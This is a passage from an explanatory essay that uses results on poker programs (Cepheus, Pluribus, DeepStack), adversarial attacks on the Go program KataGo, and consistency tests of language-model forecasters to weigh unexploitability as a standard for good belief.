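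A match against Cepheus therefore mainly measures value mistakes. To win the full 441 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2009, an opponent would have to play the specific strategy that exploits all its weaknesses. A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind as the dealer and a whole one otherwise, an average of 750 mbb/g. So someone who knew Hyperborean 2009's strategy could have won more than half as much from it as from a player who always folds.

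### Cepheus against people

An equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player who takes each seat equally often will break even on average, but Cepheus did much better than that against people.

After the solution appeared in 2015, Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play Cepheus in matches of 100 hands. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands, and Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g. Most of these players were probably not very strong, and only 7,878 of them finished a match.

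To see how Cepheus did against better players, the researchers looked at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. Ranking them by their results would have put many lucky players at the top, so the researchers split each player's hands into two sets, ranked the players on one set and measured their results on the other. From the weakest fifth to the strongest, the players lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent, so Cepheus did well even against the strongest fifth, although these were the best visitors to a website and not necessarily professionals.

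Cepheus won this money without trying to learn anything about its opponents. It didn't have to, because people make many value mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy profits from these automatically. Such a strategy doesn't profit from frequency mistakes, which is why the equilibrium strategy in Leduc hold'em won so little from the "maniac" that raised far too often. The website results don't show how much more a program could have won by adapting to each visitor.

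A program did not need low exploitability to beat experts. Polaris narrowly lost a match to professionals in 2007 and narrowly won another in 2008. The winning version had an exploitability of 235 mbb/g, more than 200 times that of Cepheus. The professionals did not find enough of its weaknesses or could not exploit them during the match.

### Six-player poker without a guarantee

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Brown and Sandholm argued in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that the goal should therefore be to beat human experts consistently, rather than to meet a particular game-theoretic standard. Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet.

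Pluribus first played against copies of itself to produce a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game. It used a form of CFR that samples some of the possible actions in each round instead of checking all of them. To make the game smaller, it considered at most 14 bet sizes at any decision and grouped similar hands, such as 9-high and 10-high straights. The calculation took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent for that time. It used less than one and a half years of processor time, compared with 900 years for Cepheus.

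After the first round of betting, Pluribus improves on the blueprint by looking ahead from its current position. Looking ahead is difficult when players have hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent will always choose evenly among the three options will calculate that playing rock every time is as good as any other strategy. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. To avoid this mistake, Pluribus's search lets each player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint itself and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Before it acts, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

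Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g after a statistical correction for luck. Brown compares this win rate to what elite professionals hope to win from weaker players in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*.

The result had a standard error of 25 mbb/g, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. A player with no advantage would do at least this well about 2.8% of the time. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15, and players with no advantage would do at least this well about 1.4% of the time. Together, the two experiments leave little doubt that Pluribus was better than these professionals,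 but how much better is very uncertain.

They also don't show how Pluribus would do against players who work together, as Bob and Cat did against Ann. The copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately team up against a professional, because they didn't know who their opponents were.

Pluribus is mixed evidence for the argument from poker to belief. It shows that methods designed for finding equilibria can produce excellent play even where they have no known guarantee. But it also beat some of the best players in the world without anyone establishing that it is hard to exploit.

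### Recent matches and language models

The game tree of two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10^164 nodes, far too many for the calculation that measured Cepheus, so researchers mostly have to rely on matches and on searches for particular weaknesses.

One of the strongest programs is GTO Wizard AI, which belongs to a company that teaches poker. It calculates an approximate equilibrium strategy as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands.

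In March 2026 Provost and colleagues used GTO Wizard AI to test general-purpose language models, which had no training specifically for poker and no access to other software. Each model played 5,000 hands. The oldest, GPT-4, lost 1,362 mbb/g, about twice as much as a program that folds whenever it can. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/g. Some of this loss came from misreading its cards, which it did in about 2% of hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit.

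Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, reduced the losses further by giving models written advice from experienced players. At each decision, a conventional program identifies the situation and selects the relevant advice, such as how often to raise with each starting hand. The model then chooses among a few reasonable actions. By May 2026, their results against GTO Wizard AI, in mbb/g, were:

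| Model | Loss without advice | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

With advice, all three models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. None of them calculated an equilibrium, although the experts who wrote the advice had learned from programs that do.

These results show that language models now make far fewer value mistakes. They are little evidence of how exploitable the models are, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents and so doesn't exploit frequency mistakes. Provost and colleagues think the models they tested are probably very exploitable. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the shared cards appeared, it raised again with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to its re-raises. A model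 could correct all its value mistakes, break even with GTO Wizard AI and still lose heavily to an opponent who studied its play.

Success against a flawed opponent is even weaker evidence. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) compares older language models with several conventional programs. CFR+ beat every model, but GPT-4o finished 41.5 and 60.5 chips ahead of two programs that do not play equilibrium strategies, and 22 chips behind a third. A player does not need anything close to an equilibrium strategy to beat those two programs.

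Language models can also write poker programs instead of playing themselves. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues entered programs written by different models in a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. This tournament has the same limitation as the early computer poker competitions, since the ranking depends on which opponents take part.

### Studying opponents

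Some people who use poker to teach good reasoning think its most interesting lessons come from studying other players, not from learning equilibrium strategies. To exploit an opponent, a player has to guess how the opponent thinks, test that guess against the opponent's play, and revise it when it is wrong. A player who has memorized an equilibrium strategy can skip this. One poker course moves away from equilibrium as soon as it can and has students write a rock-paper-scissors program that exploits opponents who are not quite random.

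Studying an opponent in this way can be profitable. In Leduc hold'em, the adaptive program won more than 40 times as much from the maniac as the equilibrium strategy did. But this approach carries the risk of being exploited in return, and it takes a lot of data. Brown and Sandholm say that, except in small games, existing methods need too many hands to match humans at exploiting opponents.

A simple calculation suggests that an opponent's weaknesses are hard to learn from play. If an opponent bluffs about half the time in some situation, it takes nearly 100 observations of that situation to estimate the frequency to within 10 percentage points. Hold'em has trillions of situations, and opponents often fold or win without showing their cards. A player therefore has to generalize from a few hands. People can do this, but they risk seeing patterns that aren't there. According to Brown and Sandholm,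 the programs that surpassed humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker were all designed to approximate an equilibrium, not to find weaknesses in their opponents.

The objection that unexploitable players ignore evidence applies less well to belief, because a reasoner whose prices stop changing is not a logical inductor. This helps logical induction as a standard but weakens poker's support for it. Cepheus and Pluribus succeeded without learning anything about their opponents during a match, so their success is not evidence that becoming unexploitable makes a reasoner good at learning.

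### What the results support

The minimax theorem had already established that unexploitable poker strategies exist. Solving heads-up limit hold'em added strong evidence that people can find one with a practical amount of computation and measure how close they are to it.

The match results give more mixed evidence on whether unexploitability is worth having. Cepheus beat every group of human players and every older program it faced, so unexploitable play can be very good. But Polaris and Pluribus also beat professionals, and neither is known to be close to unexploitable. CFR-BR did not do visibly better against Cepheus than Hyperborean 2011 did, although CFR-BR is much less exploitable. Low exploitability matters most against an opponent who can find a strategy's weaknesses, and most of the opponents in these matches could not.

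The nearest equivalent of a match for belief is letting a few chosen traders bet against a reasoner's probabilities. A trader who makes money reveals a weakness, but if none does, a different trader might still succeed, just as a best response could have won 441 mbb/g from a program that lost only 18.9 to Cepheus. Poker researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best response. Logical induction has no corresponding calculation, because its definition covers infinitely many traders over an unlimited number of days.

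## Attacks on strong programs in games too large to solve

The makers of Cepheus could calculate exactly how much it would lose to the best response to its strategy. Nobody can do this for programs that play no-limit hold'em or Go, so researchers build an attacker, have it play against the program and measure how much the attacker wins.

The best response wins at least as much as any other strategy, so an attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. In poker, the attacker has to take both seats equally often, so that neither side benefits from the dealer's advantage. If an attacker wins 200 mbb/g, the program's exploitability is at least 200 mbb/g, but it could be 2,000. If the attacker loses, the program may be nearly unexploitable, or the attack may be bad.

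These attacks are the closest experimental parallel to testing a reasoner's probabilities by letting a few traders with limited computing time bet against them.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an attack that takes little computation. The attacker needs to know how often the program would take each action with each possible hand, but it doesn't see the program's cards.

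The attacker begins by estimating which cards the program holds. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and at first the attacker treats all those that don't include its own cards as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by how often the program would have taken that action with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

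In Tom and John's game, suppose Tom bets with every ace and bluffs with half his queens. When he bets, John multiplies the probability of an ace by 1 and the probability of a queen by 1/2. After rescaling, John assigns probability 2/3 to an ace and 1/3 to a queen.

The attacker then calculates what each of its options is worth, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. Folding is worth zero. If w is the attacker's chance of having the better hand, calling is worth

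w × (pot) − (1 − w) × (cost of calling)

John has to pay $1 to call for a pot of $3, so calling is worth 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $1, or 33⅓ cents. He calls, and Tom averages 25 cents per hand instead of the 33⅓ cents he could have guaranteed himself. If Tom had bluffed with one queen in three, calling would have been worth zero and the attack would have gained nothing.

To value a bet, the attacker also calculates how often the program would fold and which hands it would keep. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the attacker has a 40% chance of winning it. Checking (passing the turn without betting) is worth 4 big blinds. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, but against the hands it keeps, the attacker wins only 20% of the time. The bet is worth

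0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 big blinds

The attacker therefore bluffs. It repeats this calculation for every bet size on its list and chooses the most valuable option.

Local best response looks only one action ahead, so it can win much less than the best possible response. Lisý and Bowling show this with a player who always calls, in a game where each player starts with 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of all hands, and the bet wins three quarters of the time, for an average profit of about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as it was a slight favourite. It won 49 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds to bet, and nothing when it could only fold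 or call. All three results are correct lower bounds on how much the same player can lose.

### Worse than folding every hand

Lisý and Bowling attacked two older versions of Hyperborean and the programs that finished second and third in the no-limit event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1. The attacker's winnings, in mbb/g, were:

| Program | Attacker can only fold or call | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
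|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 ± 68 | 619 ± 117 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 ± 56 | 574 ± 125 | 4,675 ± 152 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 ± 50 | 763 ± 84 | 3,763 ± 104 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 ± 47 | 2,429 ± 134 | 3,302 ± 122 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. Each of these programs lost more than four times as much, over 3 big blinds per hand, to the most damaging version of the attack. The top three programs had each finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in their matches at the competition, so those results did not reveal weaknesses this large.

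Lisý and Bowling did not test the winning program, Baby Tartanian8, because its designers could not support a test before the paper's deadline. They expected it to be highly exploitable too, since the designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's limit on disk space.

Act1 lost the least of the four programs in the table, but that doesn't prove it was the least exploitable, because a different attack might have won more from it. Giving the attacker more options didn't always increase its winnings. Slumbot lost 763 mbb/g when the attacker could choose among 56 bet sizes in every round, and almost five times as much when the attacker had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. When the attacker bet early, Slumbot often folded before there was much money in the pot.

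### Bets that the program has no model of

All four programs used abstractions that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, such a program has to translate each real situation into the nearest one in its model.

Hyperborean 2014's grouping of cards was enough to cause most of its losses. When Lisý and Bowling restricted the attacker to bets in Hyperborean's model, the attacker still won 4,789 ± 156 mbb/g, about as much as with the full list of bets. The attacker used the exact strength of its cards, while Hyperborean treated many different hands as the same.

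They also tested Full Cards, a program with the opposite compromise. It distinguishes every hand, but its model only allows a player to fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. An opponent limited to the same options can win at most 90 mbb/g, and local best response lost 536 mbb/g under that limit. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

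Translation can cost the program money. Suppose the pot is $100, the opponent bets $200 and the program treats this as a bet of $100. With a 35% chance of winning, calling a $100 bet would make an average profit of 0.35 × $200 − 0.65 × $100 = $5, so the program calls. But calling the actual bet loses an average of 0.65 × $200 − 0.35 × $300 = $25. Lisý and Bowling also tried a softer form of translation, which randomizes between nearby bets, but the attacker still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g.

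Full Cards is a small example of a reasoner whose hypotheses all leave out part of the world. Its strategy was nearly unexploitable in the game its designers had modelled, but this gave it little protection in the game it actually played. The designers knew what they had left out because the rules of poker define every legal bet, whereas a forecaster has no complete list to check for overlooked possibilities.

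Logical induction avoids part of this problem because its market can improve even if no trader has a complete theory of the world. A trader can profit from a single pattern, as the one who bought "odd" and "even" whenever their prices summed to less than $1 did. But traders can bet only on sentences in the market's language, so someone still has to choose a language that can describe what matters.

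### Re-solving during play

In poker, a program can reduce the damage by updating its model during the hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a no-limit program that computes no complete strategy in advance. Each time it has to act, DeepStack solves the rest of the hand from the actual situation, chooses one action and discards the solution.

Solving each situation separately is risky in a game with hidden cards. How often Tom should bluff with a queen depends on how often he would bet with an ace, so a program with no record of how it has been playing could bluff far too often. DeepStack therefore stores two lists. The first gives the probability that it would have reached the current point with each of its possible hands. The second gives the most the opponent should be able to win from there with each hand they might hold. If every new solution stays within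 those limits, the opponent gains nothing from DeepStack solving each situation afresh.

Neither list changes when the opponent bets. If the opponent bets an unusual amount, DeepStack adds that exact amount to the pot and solves from there, so it never has to translate the bet into one of a different size.

Solving all the way to the end of the hand would take too long early on, so DeepStack uses neural networks to estimate what later situations are worth. The researchers trained the two main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations. They also proved that the strategy's exploitability is less than

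k₁ε + k₂/√T

where ε is a limit on the networks' errors, T is the number of rounds of CFR at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, the proof doesn't apply to the program that actually played. To decide within five seconds on a single graphics card, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead. It can still be wrong about which bets are coming, but it doesn't misread a bet once the opponent has made it.

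DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 486 ± 40 mbb/g after a correction for luck. The researchers also tried four versions of the local best response attack against it, which lost 428, 383, 775 and 602 mbb/g. The version that lost 775 had won between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1.

This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the weaknesses that the attack exploited in the earlier programs. One version of the attack concentrated on the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. But Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the results "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless". Local best response also lost to Full Cards, by 536 mbb/g, in a setting where a better attacker could have won 90. The test therefore can't establish whether DeepStack's exploitability is close to zero or several hundred mbb/g.

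### An attack on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Unlike in poker, both players can see everything, but the game has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a best response. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search that examines possible continuations. Its strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, counted in "visits".

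KataGo learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself. Idealized versions of self-play converge to an unexploitable strategy, so one might expect KataGo to have few serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary started with random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the numbers inside that network. The researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, because losing almost every game to the strongest version would have made learning difficult.

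Researchers first found an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

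They repeated the training against this protected version and found a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

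If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes each colour equally often, the value of Go is zero. If an attacker wins 97.3% of games against a program, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95. A player who resigned at the start of every game would have an exploitability of 1.

The adversary plays Go badly overall but beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blind spot. Human amateurs beat it, though they would have no chance against KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computation used for KataGo, so greater resources don't explain its wins.

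The attack also exposed a flaw in KataGo's beliefs. The program estimates its chance of winning at every move, and in these games the estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the adversary captured the ring, often until the move before. At those odds, a bettor who knew about the attack could have paid less than a cent for a ticket worth $1 if the adversary won. KataGo's estimates were much more accurate in games against itself, so checking ordinary games would not have revealed the problem.

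Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People were much better at applying the method to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

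KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary use can therefore leave a huge weakness undiscovered. This is a reason not to conclude much if nobody has yet made money from a reasoner's probabilities.

### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against them at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

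Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training and added two of their own. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in each of nine rounds, then trained an adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This should have removed the blind spot if the convolutional design had caused it.

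New ring attacks beat all three:

| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, also reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A different adversary played against each version, so this doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to exploit by May 2024.

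The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It leads the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it from capturing one in return. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective when KataGo searched more.

The nine rounds of training worked against the attacks they included. With enough search, the final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But when the researchers trained a new adversary without using any of the intermediate versions, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. When KataGo searched more, at 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games. The defences therefore blocked known attacks and made new ones harder, but they didn't make KataGo safe.

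Human players find the different ring attacks similar and about equally easy to answer. But changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it could be enough to make the attack work against KataGo again. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack but hard to defend against an attacker who can adapt.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported some progress with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the average probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91% with the mixed one. This suggests that the mixed network handles rings better. But they did not train a new adversary against it, and new adversaries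 defeated the earlier defences.

KataGo has improved a great deal since those attacks. Its training site announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* credits the transformer networks with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No one appears to have published an attack on these newest networks, or a test showing that they resist one. The earlier transformer lost to a ring attack, so the change of design alone is little reassurance.

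A match in July 2026 illustrates the difference between strength and exploitability. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game he chose an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up, and then defended his lead. Shin needed the handicap to win by playing good Go, whereas Pelrine, who knew about the blind spot, could give an older KataGo nine stones and still win.

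### Testing beliefs against a finite list of traders

KataGo stopped losing to the attacks in its training, but small variations on them still worked. The same could happen to a forecaster who lets traders bet against her and corrects her probabilities whenever one of them finds a pattern she has missed. She will soon stop losing to those traders. Withstanding a finite set of traders shows that a reasoner is safe from them, and perhaps from similar ones, but the Go results suggest that this safety may extend to far fewer new traders than we would expect.

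The logical induction algorithm's list of traders already includes every efficient one, even those nobody has thought of, so it doesn't have to search for attacks. In effect, it continues the rounds of attack and defence forever. Its defence is also more precise, because MarketMaker finds prices at which the traders on the list together can gain almost nothing, whereas retraining KataGo against an adversary rarely eliminated that adversary's wins.

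Even so, the algorithm adds only one trader a day, so on day 9 the tenth trader may already be winning, just as a tenth adversary could beat a program trained for nine rounds.

The algorithm also needs a great deal of computation to avoid searching for attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The algorithm instead runs every trader on its list, including all the useless ones, which is one reason it is impractical. Anyone with an ordinary computer has to choose which traders to test, and so faces the same problem as KataGo's developers.

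Tseng and colleagues suggest also measuring progress by how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. This resembles the way logical induction limits traders by their computing time, and it would make sense for belief too. A reasoner who can be exploited only by someone with a thousand times her resources is in a better position than one who can be exploited by someone with far fewer resources than she has. But known attacks give only an upper limit on the computation needed. The attack that won 42% of games after the nine rounds took 26% as much computation as training the defended program, and somebody may yet find a way to do the same with less.

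All this weakens the third of the four claims, that unexploitability can be measured. Even in games with fixed rules, researchers can measure it exactly only when the game is small enough, and belief about mathematics or the world is a much larger subject than no-limit hold'em. But an incomplete test can still be very useful. Local best response can be written down in a few lines, and it revealed flaws of more than 3,000 mbb/g in programs that had seemed nearly equal. Traders who bet against a forecaster could also expose large errors, even if they could never prove that none were left.

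Unlike the programs in these experiments, a reasoner can also learn from losses as they happen. KataGo didn't learn from its defeats during a match, so the adversary could keep winning with the same trick. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. A logical inductor has to change its prices in response to its losses, since a trader could otherwise repeat a winning bet forever, and an ordinary forecaster can change hers after her first bad bet.

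## Tests of real forecasts by arbitrage

If unexploitability is worth having in belief, forecasts that are harder to exploit should also be more accurate. Researchers can test this on forecasts about elections, sport or the economy, because they can score each forecast once the outcome is known. In most of these tests, they look for arbitrage, the kind of sure profit a Dutch book gives a bookmaker.

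The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example of why counting correct predictions is not enough. In the example, an event has a true probability of 60%, Alice forecasts 60%, and Bob forecasts 100%. They are right equally often because both expect the event to happen, but Alice's average Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

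### An arbitrage score for forecasters

The Brier score of a forecast about 2028 can't be calculated until 2028, but the forecast may already contradict another one. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models for such contradictions. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.

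GPT-4o then turned these into sets of logically related questions. For example, it could combine a question about an American law with one about a Canadian policy to ask whether both will happen. Language models also checked the results and removed combinations that nobody would care about and sets whose wording did not fit the intended relation. The researchers put each question to the forecaster separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

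The tests covered ten rules of probability. Some are simple, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Others involve conditional forecasts. For example, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability that both happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 60% and "not A" a probability of 50%. At fixed prices, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.10, pay out $1 on whichever turned out true, and keep 10 cents. The trader could repeat this without limit, so any inconsistency, however small, would yield unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market maker whose prices move as the trader trades. The price of A falls from 60 to about 55 cents and the price of "not A" from 50 to about 45 cents, when they add up to $1 and no more profit is possible. By then the trader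 has sold about 0.2 shares of each at an average combined price of $1.05, for a sure profit of about 1 cent.

The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in this way. If the forecaster gives A a probability of p and "not A" a probability of q, it is

score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the score is −2 ln(0.5477 + 0.4472), or about 0.01. It is zero only if p and q add up to 1. An error of the same size gets a higher score near certainty. For example, probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their score is 0.057.

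### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if its score was at least 0.01, as in the example. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, gave inconsistent forecasts for more than half of the pairs of questions about an event and its opposite.

The researchers then compared forecasters' arbitrage scores with their Brier scores. Both scores measure error, so a positive correlation means that the less exploitable forecasters were also more accurate.

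| Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events together are no likelier than either, and no less likely than the two forecasts allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A, times B given A, equals both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The overall correlation fits the case for unexploitability, but the simplest Dutch book gave the opposite result on the news questions. A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from obeying a rule, was a better guide to accuracy than the sure profit, with higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

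These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which used the same model with different instructions. Even if all 14 had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.05 to 0.81.

General ability could also explain much of the pattern, since a more capable model may contradict itself less and forecast better without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects that doesn't test consistency between forecasts. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than those for arbitrage.

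### Forcing a forecaster to be consistent

One way to separate the two explanations is to remove a forecaster's contradictions and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asks the model a related question, calculates the prices at which arbitrage would stop, and answers with the new price. In the earlier example, it would answer 55% instead of 60%. The program can then apply the same correction to its own answers. After four rounds, the results on the news questions were:

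| Rule imposed | Average score on that rule | Average score on all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and rewording | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| A forecast is the weighted average of its conditional forecasts | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

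Each correction worked on the rule it was meant to enforce, but two of the four made the forecasts less accurate. Making the probabilities of opposites add up to 1 also more than doubled the average score on the rule for conditional forecasts, from 0.062 to 0.131. A trader who could no longer make one bet could have made more money from another.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy. The table weakly supports the broader standard, since accuracy improved in the two cases where the average score on all ten rules clearly fell. But after two rounds of correcting both opposites and rewording, accuracy was worse, with the Brier score up to 0.195, even though that average was slightly below its starting value. These results come from only four experiments on one small model, so they are not conclusive.

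A forecaster can also easily satisfy a few rules without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies all three rules that the researchers imposed.

### A follow-up with newer models

A contradiction between forecasts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less accurate.

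Several remedies for self-contradiction were tested on GPT-5.1 with access to web search, using 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote roughly six related questions for each one. GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself often. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

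In the most elaborate remedy, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6, to read a group of related forecasts with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each and produce new ones. They rewarded it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They also trained versions without some of these components.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in failures to add up to 100% |
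|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | 100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | 100% |
| Averaging ten separate forecasts of each event | −6.6% | 42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | 86% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | 52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | 82% |

One of the two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy slightly, and the other reduced it. The trained model was about as accurate without any reward for consistency, since the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% could easily be due to chance. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the model remained almost as consistent but lost most of its gain in accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from better use of evidence.

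Simple corrections may do so little partly because they treat the forecasts they combine as equally reliable when some are worse than others. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 when asked about the opposite events. A consistent forecaster would get the same score on both.

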